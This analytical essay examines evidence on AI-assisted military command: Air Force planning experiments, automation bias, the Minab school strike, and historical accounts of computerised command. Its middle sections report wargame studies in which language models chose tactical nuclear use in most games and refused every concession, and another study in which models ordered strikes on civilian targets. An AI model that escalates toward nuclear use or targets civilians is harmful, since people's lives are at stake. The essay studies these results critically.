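The companies that supply AI also benefit from the idea of a race. Schmidt's commission had members from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell computing to the government. Their interest is a reason to look closely at the evidence they offer, though they may still be right. IBM had a similar interest, and it was right that telephones and plexiglass could not cope with jets.

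Russia is the usual example of a rival already using autonomous weapons, but the evidence is mixed. CSIS urges the Pentagon to experiment now because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". But earlier in the same report, CSIS finds that no country has fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. This earlier finding is more careful, and it is a better reason to experiment than to delegate quickly.

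Even with good evidence that a rival had automated a decision, the United States would still have to judge whether to do the same. If the rival's software reacts within minutes to whatever its sensors detect, American commanders might do better to feed it decoys than to buy equally fast software. Automating the same decision makes most sense where both sides have the same short time to make it, as in defense against drones.

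The war in Ukraine also suggests a different model to copy, in which software is built around the needs of front-line units. Delta, the Ukrainian army's battle-management software, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. When units asked for video, secure messages and ways to tell friendly drones from hostile ones, programmers added them. Russian military writers have named Delta as a Ukrainian advantage. Russia has shelved its twenty-year-old counterpart to JADC2 in favor of tools built for front-line units. In the typical drone strike that CSIS describes, a commander still decides whether to attack.

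## Does AI make command decisions faster and better?

In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, said that AI could speed up and improve commanders' decisions. These are separate claims, because a faster decision can be a worse one. Exercises since 2025 provide good evidence that software drafts plans much faster than officers do. There is little evidence that commanders who use it make better decisions, and some evidence that they make worse ones.

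### Eight seconds or sixteen minutes

The best measurements of speed come from a series of Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Officers and software each drew up *courses of action*, the alternative plans that a staff offers its commander. A follow-up called MASH linked several tools. The figures below for the second DASH round come from Breaking Defense (2025), those for the third from Henley's official Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and those for MASH from DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

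| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, 2025 | Plan strikes on given targets with given aircraft and weapons | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan airstrikes, move aircraft to new bases, and handle space, cyber and electronic-warfare problems | About 19 minutes, with 48 percent of plans workable | Under a minute, with 97 percent workable for the best tool |
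| MASH, May 2026 | Identify what is happening, match forces to it and draft plans | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time |

In DASH-2 the software took less than a second per plan and people took more than five minutes, about 400 times as long. Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and mentions one case in which 70 percent of the recommendations were valid. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent of those are valid, 90 are not, and an officer who spends a minute on each plan needs five hours to check all 300. In practice the officer will look only at the few plans that the software ranks highest, so the ranking rule matters more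 than the number of plans.

The third round also measured quality. The software's apparent twofold advantage over people is based on the best tool's score, 97 percent, and the figure for people in general, 48 percent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports several cautions from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. Participants had an hour to solve them after reading about 20 pages of new material. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so that its software could use it.

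Under pressure, people forgot parts of the briefing that the computer retained. The computer would keep that advantage in a real headquarters, but it might not have such clean data there. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to a minute would save about 7 percent. The Air Force hopes to speed up the other steps too, and MASH covered three functions instead of one.

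The MASH figure comes from one captain, who gave it while the Air Force was still analyzing the data. He was comparing his team's work with its work a week earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. RAND's air-defense crews of the 1950s also improved greatly within weeks, without better computers.

Figures from real operations are harder to interpret. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Officers credit AI with helping them work through the data. But nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same staff could have prepared without it, so these totals don't measure how much time the software saved.

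### How good is a model's advice?

The Air Force judged a plan good if it was workable, but a workable plan can still be unwise. The evidence on that comes from small exercises and simulations.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an exercise for Army strategists on July 1, 2025. Students drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack with help from Donovan, a Scale AI system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first one. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor Donovan accounted for it, though any real dispute with China would probably involve it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent.

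One exercise can't establish that. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and describe no comparison group that worked without the software. The students missed Taiwan too, and GPT-4o is an old model. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that training on existing knowledge keeps models from producing anything new, but AI's recent mathematical proofs count against this. The proofs count less against their example, because a mathematical question comes fully stated, whereas the students needed someone to notice what the scenario left out.

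In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave more recent models a harder test. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model learned that this was an accident.

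Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when it had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost all four games it played against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. This matters for command because a shortage of time is the usual reason for consulting a machine. An officer who tells a model that only 20 minutes remain may get more aggressive advice than one who asks the same question without mentioning the time.

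Payne's sample is small, and he acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. No people played the same games, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which earlier models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced all three models Payne tested, so his percentages are a poor guide to how current models would behave, but they are still a good reason to test each new model with and without a deadline.

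In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied violations of the law of war rather than escalation. He ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose civilian targets, which the law forbids, and their rates of violation ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall also scored each attack for the civilian casualties it would cause, and the average score rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it.

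Drinkall tested public models without military adaptation and does not claim to predict how an adapted system would behave. He compared the models with each other, not with officers. Still, if one model orders almost four times as many unlawful strikes as another, a headquarters that switches models changes its legal risk, perhaps without knowing it. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to test for such differences.

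### "The machine said it was okay"

An officer is supposed to catch a model's mistakes, but Wilcox and Metcalf describe a second exercise, on July 18, 2025, in which a team was slow to do so. The team was planning a campaign in the Pacific and asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but required resources the team did not have. The players noticed the shortage half an hour into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan because the machine had approved it. They almost lost the game because of the delay.

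That is a clear case of automation bias, but it involves one team. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from a person or from AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers may behave differently. But if officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make a staff more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

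Training also can't give officers more time. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, who teach at the Army War College, compare officers in a fast AI-assisted headquarters to a scene from the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend must wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When they fall behind, they hide the chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

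If software sends an officer 60 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, the officer can check 20, and the backlog grows by 40 an hour. Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise in at least three ways:

- **Bundling.** The officer approves recommendations in groups. With groups of three, one check covers each group and the backlog disappears, but the officer no longer knows what is in each decision.
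- **Deference.** The officer approves each recommendation after a glance. An Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender, a system that proposed bombing targets in Gaza, recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a stamp of approval.
- **Changing the settings.** The officer lowers the priority of some decisions, or lets the software handle more of them, without permission.

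In each case a person stays formally in the loop while the machine makes more of the decisions. Wiener's argument about timely control led to the same conclusion in 1960, but Hill and Gerras add an account of what people do when they can't keep up. Their evidence is mostly analogy and the testimony of a few Israeli officers, so they have described a plausible danger without measuring how common it is. They also conclude, unusually, that machines will probably end up making lethal decisions without people, and that a machine designed to spare human life might choose more humanely than an officer who rubber-stamps a machine's advice.

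They assume that nobody can slow the belt, though in an air campaign the commander often can.

Critics of military AI also worry that a person's formal approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses raised this concern on September 16, 2026, before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The witnesses listed in the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) include academic researchers and staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. They spoke seven months after a strike that had made this theoretical concern a political one.

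### What do we know about Minab?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts run as high as 175. Most of the dead were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites satellite images that show the building inside the base until a wall appears between 2013 and 2016.

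Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, and Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect them before the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Most of what we know about the investigation therefore comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and other outlets have repeated their account.

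The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* attributes the strike mainly to an outdated record. It reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but entered them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility. Officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first day, which left less time to check targets.

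EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the AI-based Maven Smart System recommended the site as a target. Officials also told Bloomberg that some officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built tools to look for such inconsistencies.

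The public evidence does not establish that software chose the school on its own, or that officers working without AI would have spared it. The same database would have misled them. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but we don't know how long anyone spent reviewing the target or how much thought that person gave the decision. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking indiscriminately, but that finding concerns the country's conduct, not the software.

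Even if AI made no mistake of its own, speed can turn a few old records into many wrong strikes:

*expected wrong strikes = targets × share of bad records × share of bad records that reviewers miss*

Suppose that 1 percent of target records are out of date. A staff that prepares 100 targets and misses 20 percent of the bad records can expect 0.2 wrong strikes. If software works as promised and lets the staff prepare 1,000 targets, but the hurried reviewers now miss 70 percent of the bad records, the staff can expect 7 wrong strikes. The number of wrong strikes rises 35-fold, while the number of targets rises tenfold.

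Relying on invented facts is a different kind of error from relying on outdated ones. In September 2026, three senior Democratic senators asked for investigations of Minab and of a second case, in which American forces called off a planned interception because of intelligence that an AI system may have made up. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

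### Good data and agreed goals

Why would software do so well in Las Vegas and so badly, or at least so uselessly, at Minab? Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, offers an explanation that concerns institutions more than technology. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Most of AI's successes have come in business.
2. Businesses operate under laws and shared standards, which make data plentiful and give a system many chances to learn from similar cases.
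3. Wars are rare and violent, and each side hides information from the other.
4. AI should therefore work best in the parts of war that most resemble an orderly business, and armed forces that want to use it elsewhere must first create that order.

Lindsay distinguishes replacing something from making other things more valuable. Cheaper bread replaces expensive bread, but it also increases the demand for butter and jam. In an earlier article, "Prediction and Judgment" (2022), he and the economist Avi Goldfarb applied this idea to decisions. AI makes *prediction* cheap, meaning the use of available data to fill in missing information. This raises the value of good data and of *judgment*, which means deciding what outcomes are worth. Applied to cases in a headquarters, their scheme looks like this:

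| | People agree on the goal | The goal is unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Automate, as in scheduling fuel deliveries | Combine people and machines, as in choosing among workable plans |
| **Poor data** | Automation is premature, as in approving targets from old records | Leave it to people, as in deciding whether to widen a war |

The organizers of the DASH experiments supplied good data, including each weapon's chance of success against each target, and a company then cleaned it. Everyone worked from the same statement of the commander's intent. At Minab, people agreed on the goal of hitting military targets and not schools, but the data was wrong. A better model using the same faulty record would still have had no basis for detecting the error.

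This explanation fits both cases. It also fits the record of earlier military software, which was better at moving supplies than at finding an enemy. Lindsay's forecasting was less successful. He joked in 2023 that war at machine speed would always be ten years away, and less than three years later American officers used AI to help prepare more than 1,000 strikes in a day. His theory is consistent with this, since a large headquarters with a standard targeting process is a very orderly institution. But a theory that can count any success as a sign of good institutions is hard to test. For a fair test, researchers would have to rate the data and goals before seeing how the system performed.

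### Compared with what?

Defenders of AI in command can reply that its critics compare it with an ideal staff. Staffs without AI have made terrible mistakes of the same kind. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls two American strikes in Afghanistan. One in 2015 killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and one in 2021 killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The New York Times found many more cases in a hidden Pentagon archive. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, American forces attacked a building after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object", which was actually a child, into a fighting position.

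Models are also improving faster than staffs. The most discouraging exercises and simulations above used GPT-4o or models of about the same age, and the tools that matched people's accuracy in DASH-2 took only two weeks to develop. General models can read untidy reports that older software could not use, so they may depend less on the order that Lindsay thinks AI needs. But newer models are not always more cautious. Payne found that GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4o, could look restrained in one game and use nuclear weapons in the next.

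We can't yet say whether AI lowers the rate of mistakes, because we would need to know how many strikes per thousand go wrong with and without it. The record of human errors consists mostly of those that outsiders or later reviews uncovered. The Pentagon may not be collecting the figures for AI either, since some project officials told the Government Accountability Office that they did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems. Military Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, but that figure predates the current software.

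The most persuasive part of the reply is that AI could check targets instead of producing more of them. The Minab school had its own website, and its playground was visible from above. Some targeting experts hope software could compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If such a check flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and each took an officer half an hour to resolve, ten officers would need two and a half hours, and the commander would have to hold those 50 attacks until they finished.

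## Why has the idea of machine-assisted command lasted?

In every decade since 1950, people in or near the Pentagon have proposed giving computers a larger role in command, although most of the big programs disappointed their sponsors. Faster weapons and better computers explain some of this persistence, but not why the Air Force used computers to hunt trucks, or why the United States kept a person in the decision that allowed the least time, whether to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Several scholars have therefore looked for reasons in officers' beliefs about war and in the influence of the scientists who advised them.

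### Heroes and machines

Ian Reynolds, a political scientist, asks how delegation to machines gained support among officers who admired the "decisive", "intuitive" and "audacious" commander. According to *From Heroes to Machines?* (2023), CISAC's announcement of a talk he gave at Stanford, he argues that American military thinkers came to value speed and knowledge more highly after the Second World War. These beliefs became "cultural resources", ideas that advocates of AI could draw on without having to defend them.

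Suppose a colonel has software that drafts a plan in 8 seconds instead of 16 minutes. If the headquarters takes the value of speed for granted, the colonel only has to show the time saved. Otherwise, somebody will ask what the commander would do with the extra 16 minutes. Reynolds quotes General John Murray, who told Congress in 2020 that "nobody is arguing with the concept" of JADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect the services. People could have accepted the concept because they already held beliefs like this one about speed, or simply because it was a good concept.

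The conflict between heroes and machines may also have been milder than Reynolds suggests, because generals had relied on staffs for more than a century. In E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions*, he describes how Army and Marine planners list "decision points", moments when the commander will probably have to choose, and set out the options for each in a table. One entry might be to destroy a bridge if enemy tanks reach the river before noon. A software report of the tanks then largely determines the choice, but the general still gives the order and can feel decisive.

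*The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015), a student thesis, finds that many in the Air Force did not trust SAGE at first, and that the rival design from Michigan suited the service's traditions better. According to the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards*, scientists and engineers took the initiative, and building SAGE then helped reorganize the armed forces around centralized command. If so, the faith in computers was partly a result of SAGE and not its cause. Reynolds's explanation therefore fits 1969, when the Army's chief of staff was promising an automated battlefield, better than 1950.

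### Computers as symbols

The historian Paul Edwards thinks computers served the Cold War as symbols as well as tools. *We Defend Every Place*, the first chapter of his book *The Closed World* (1996), takes its title from General Douglas MacArthur, who told senators in 1951 that America could and should defend every place against communism. Containment, the policy of keeping Soviet power within its existing borders, treated the globe as one enclosed battlefield. A room full of screens made it easier to believe that someone could watch over it and manage it.

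He borrowed the term "closed world" from a Shakespeare critic, who used it for plays set inside a castle or a walled city, where everything the characters do bears on a single struggle. Nuclear weapons strengthened this way of thinking. Nobody could try out a nuclear war, so planners relied on simulations, and a good result in a simulation became a political achievement in itself.

If computers mattered as symbols, some programs should have succeeded politically while failing militarily. Paul Edwards's main example is SAGE. In a passage that Volmar quotes, Edwards argues that it would not have worked in a war but "worked as ideology" by making people feel less helpless. He adds that it also worked as industrial policy because it paid for a new computer industry. Volmar shares Edwards's suspicion of SAGE but points out that nobody could have predicted the industrial benefits when the Air Force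 began paying for it, so they can't explain that decision.

The end of the Cold War is a harder problem for this explanation. If containment had sustained the idea, interest should have faded in the 1990s, but the Army started Future Combat Systems in 1999, when the United States had no enemy comparable to the Soviet Union. The Army's network was also an attractive symbol, but Robert Gates still canceled the program's vehicles ten years later.

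### Borrowing from science

Bousquet (2009) argues in *The scientific way of warfare* that armies also borrow ideas from the leading science of their time. *Chet Richards*, a review on Zenpundit by John Boyd's former collaborator, summarizes Bousquet's four periods. In the age of the clock, armies drilled soldiers to move in regular lines. The engine brought an interest in energy and probability. The computer brought central control through feedback, and the network brought an interest in units that organize themselves. Bousquet calls the last period "chaoplexic", after the sciences of chaos and complexity.

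Swedish Defence University's *How scientific ideas are reflected in practices of war* (2022) quotes Bousquet on the change from the third period to the fourth. He says the American hierarchy became jammed in Vietnam, and the obsession with information sometimes misled the United States about how the war was going. Officers then turned to theories of decentralized networks. On this account, the idea of machine-assisted command has lasted because its advocates keep restating it in the language of newer science. Bousquet's example in E-International Relations is "mosaic warfare", a recent American concept for combining many varied units, which draws on chaos and complexity.

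Boyd drew on thermodynamics and General Donn Starry's reformers drew on a theory of living systems, which is good evidence that military thinkers borrowed from science. But in 1953 the Air Force had to choose between Lincoln Laboratory's centralized design and Michigan's more local one. Both groups of engineers had the same science available, so the science can't explain why one wanted much more centralization than the other. Bousquet also accepts that his periods overlap, and he is right that trenches and drone swarms appear together in Ukraine. But the more the periods overlap, the harder it is to find a case that would count against his theory. The theory explains the form of each proposal better than it explains why anyone wanted a machine at all.

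### What physicists could calculate

Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013) is about missile defense, which needed even faster computers than SAGE. She found that the government's leading science advisers in the 1950s were mostly physicists. They knew computers would be essential but had no accepted way to judge the risks of software, so they concentrated on radars and missiles, which they could analyze with physics.

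A physicist can calculate that doubling a radar's range takes 16 times the power if nothing else changes, because range grows only with the fourth root of power. No similar law gives the number of hidden errors in a program. If a program has 10 million lines and one serious error in every 100,000, it contains 100 serious errors. But that rate is a guess based on other programs, and nobody can stage a nuclear attack to see which errors matter.

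Computer scientists gradually gained enough standing to make this argument. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend the country against missiles. He argued that nobody could trust its software, because the first realistic test would be a war.

Slayton's explanation fits SAGE well. In 1952 scientists estimated what share of the bombers a better defense could destroy, but software caused the largest single delay. The explanation fits the present less well, because computer scientists now have plenty of influence and software's failures are well known. In his 2026 strategy, Pete Hegseth mentions the danger of "imperfect alignment" and accepts it. Ignorance of software's risks may help explain how earlier programs began, but officials today know the risks and are willing to go ahead.

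### Speed, computers, rivals and money

The increasing speed of war is the simplest explanation, but it seems to be only a partial one. *From Platforms to Control*, a Strategy Bridge review of Thomas Rid's history of cybernetics, traces the Air Force's interest in control to the need to shoot down aircraft that moved too fast for people to make the calculations. This is convincing for gun directors and for SAGE. It is less convincing for the targeting of trucks in Laos, which were slow, or for later proposals, since a long-range missile takes about as long to arrive now as it did in 1960.

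A shortage of attention better explains the case of the trucks, where thousands of sensors produced more signals than analysts could have sorted by hand. Headquarters have the same shortage. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) describes how they grew to handle information from the air, space and other new domains, with diminishing returns.

Better computers explain much about which jobs people handed over and when, but less about why people wanted to hand them over in the first place. Jay Forrester's group was proposing military computers in 1948, before any could do the work. Steady improvement did make the idea hard to disprove, because after each failure advocates could say that the attempt had come too early. Sometimes they were right. For example, today's programs can reliably find a truck in a photograph, which those of the 1980s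 could not do.

Pressure from rivals explains some of the timing. A Soviet thermonuclear test in 1953 freed money for air defense, but funding often faced severe challenges from within the military, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense*. The Soviet threat also did not determine what the military should buy, since General Vandenberg thought the answer to Soviet bombers was more American bombers.

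Contractors and agencies gained too. Volmar reports that air-defense work once brought the System Development Corporation $40 million a year. The sums are larger now, and Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* mentions a ten-year, $5.6 billion Army contract with the software company Salesforce for AI-enabled systems. But the System Development Corporation's financial interest did not save SAGE, and the company's income from air defense fell to $15 million in 1969 and $5 million in 1971. Contractors seem to have been better at finding new customers than at preserving old programs. MITRE, for instance, used its experience with SAGE in work on civilian air traffic control.

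### Why air defense and not retaliation?

American planners faced short deadlines in both air defense and nuclear retaliation during the same years. They automated much of air defense but kept a person involved in nuclear retaliation.

Another explanation comes from *Histories of artificial intelligence* (2023), in which Ali, Dick and colleagues treat AI as an extension of managers' authority and a means of consolidating power.

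| If this were the main reason | We would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons became faster | Planners automate retaliation first, because missiles leave the least time | They automated part of the defense against slower bombers |
| Computers improved | Planners automate retaliation once a computer can follow a launch rule | A simple rule was probably within reach by the 1960s, but no president adopted one |
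| Officers valued speed | Many officers call for automatic retaliation | Such proposals had little success |
| Computers symbolized total control | Leaders want an automatic deterrent | Herman Kahn described one mainly to show what was wrong with it |
| Leaders wanted more power over subordinates | Leaders automate the work below them but keep their own decisions | They mostly did, although Eisenhower let some commanders retaliate without him |

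In the 2022 edition of *The Scientific Way of Warfare*, Bousquet counts a single chain of command over nuclear weapons among the benefits of centralization. That is a reason to have one decision-maker, but it does not settle whether it should be a person or a machine.

Speed did bring computers into nuclear warning. Borning (1987) considered it "quite impossible at present to do without computers" in these systems, because the time for analyzing the data was so short. The decision that followed was different because of what a mistake would cost. A rough rule for a careful planner would be to automate a step if

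*loss from waiting for a person > chance of a machine error × loss from that error*

When SAGE guided a fighter, a delay of even a minute could ruin the interception, while a wrong heading did little harm if the computer corrected it a few seconds later. In nuclear retaliation, submarines made waiting less dangerous, and one error could have killed hundreds of millions of people. The same comparison of delay and error fits the division of work inside SAGE, where the computer steered the fighter but an officer decided whether to attack. Soviet leaders had reason to fear that a first strike would kill them before they could respond. Waiting was more dangerous for them, which may help explain why they built a partly automatic system.

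The rule does not specify whose losses count. A bomb dropped on the wrong spot in Laos was as irreversible as a missile launch, yet the Air Force let computers release bombs on targets that the crews never saw. Paul Edwards cites an Air Force estimate, which he considers conservative, that American operations along the trail turned 13,000 civilians into refugees. Commanders who gave little weight to these Laotian losses would have found the automation easy to justify.

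### A computer looking for a job

A planner's rule can explain where the armed forces automated, but not why the idea kept returning after failures. Volmar offers an explanation based on the *garbage can model*, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. In this model, problems and solutions circulate separately in an organization, and people join them when a chance to make a decision comes along, rather than noticing a problem and then looking for a solution. March compared the process to soccer on a round, sloping field with many goals, where players come and go and kick whichever ball is near toward a goal they like. Afterward, the organization describes the result as if someone had planned it.

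Norman Kristy, a RAND analyst who studied SAGE sites in 1963, reported a common opinion that its engineers had designed it backward, starting with a large computer that was "looking for a job". That computer was Whirlwind, which was given a role in air defense after the Soviet atomic test. Similarly, sensors meant for the Ho Chi Minh Trail were also used at Khe Sanh.

The garbage can model best explains the idea's return, because a program that ends leaves behind engineers and companies that need a new problem to solve with their half-working technology. It is weaker as a theory, since almost any untidy decision can seem to fit it. Volmar says he uses the model to clarify the story, not to test the model. Chance also only partly explains the match between Whirlwind and air defense, because the Air Force needed to process radar reports as they arrived and Whirlwind was one of the few machines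 that could.

### What can a historical parallel show?

Supporters of AI in command can accept this history and still object that it proves nothing about present systems, and they are partly right. Hubert Dreyfus concluded from the weak programs of the early 1960s that digital computers would never do things they now do routinely. Reynolds, who calls machine-assisted command a recurring dream, concedes that the technology has become much more capable. Elkus (2015), in *The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis*, recommends studying such precedents but warns that "history is not destiny".

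Counting failures does not help much either. A standard rule of thumb, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised, estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as

*(past successes + 1) ÷ (past attempts + 2)*

If we count the four big programs that followed SAGE as failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 6 chance of success, or about 17 percent. If we add two successes, SAGE's guidance of fighters and the DART planning software of the Gulf War, the chance rises to 3 in 8, or about 38 percent. The answer depends heavily on which cases we choose. The rule also assumes that the next attempt will resemble the earlier ones, which is what the two sides disagree about.

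Histories of military hype tend to favor failures, because people stop noticing automation that works. Elkus describes software that used game theory to schedule random police patrols on Los Angeles public transit, the same kind of calculation that the Navy paper of 1961 had proposed for positioning an aircraft carrier. Most passengers would never have known that a computer was choosing where the police went.

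A parallel can show that an argument is old. An official who says that war has only now become too fast for people is wrong about the history, though perhaps right about the need. Westmoreland's promise of "sound and timely decisions" closely resembles the language of the JADC2 strategy. The similarity is evidence of a shared hope, but it doesn't show that the results will be the same.

A historical parallel is more useful when it identifies why something failed, because we can then check whether the cause is still present. The burden of maintaining rules held back the expert systems of the 1980s, but we can infer little from that about models that learn from examples. Igloo White had no reliable independent count of the trucks it destroyed. A better computer would not have fixed this, so it is fair to ask who checks the results of AI-assisted strikes.

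The same test applies to successes. DART worked well partly because planners knew how many ships a port could unload in a day. Anyone who cites DART as evidence that software can choose targets would have to show that a targeting staff's information about what is inside a building is as good as the planners' information about ports.
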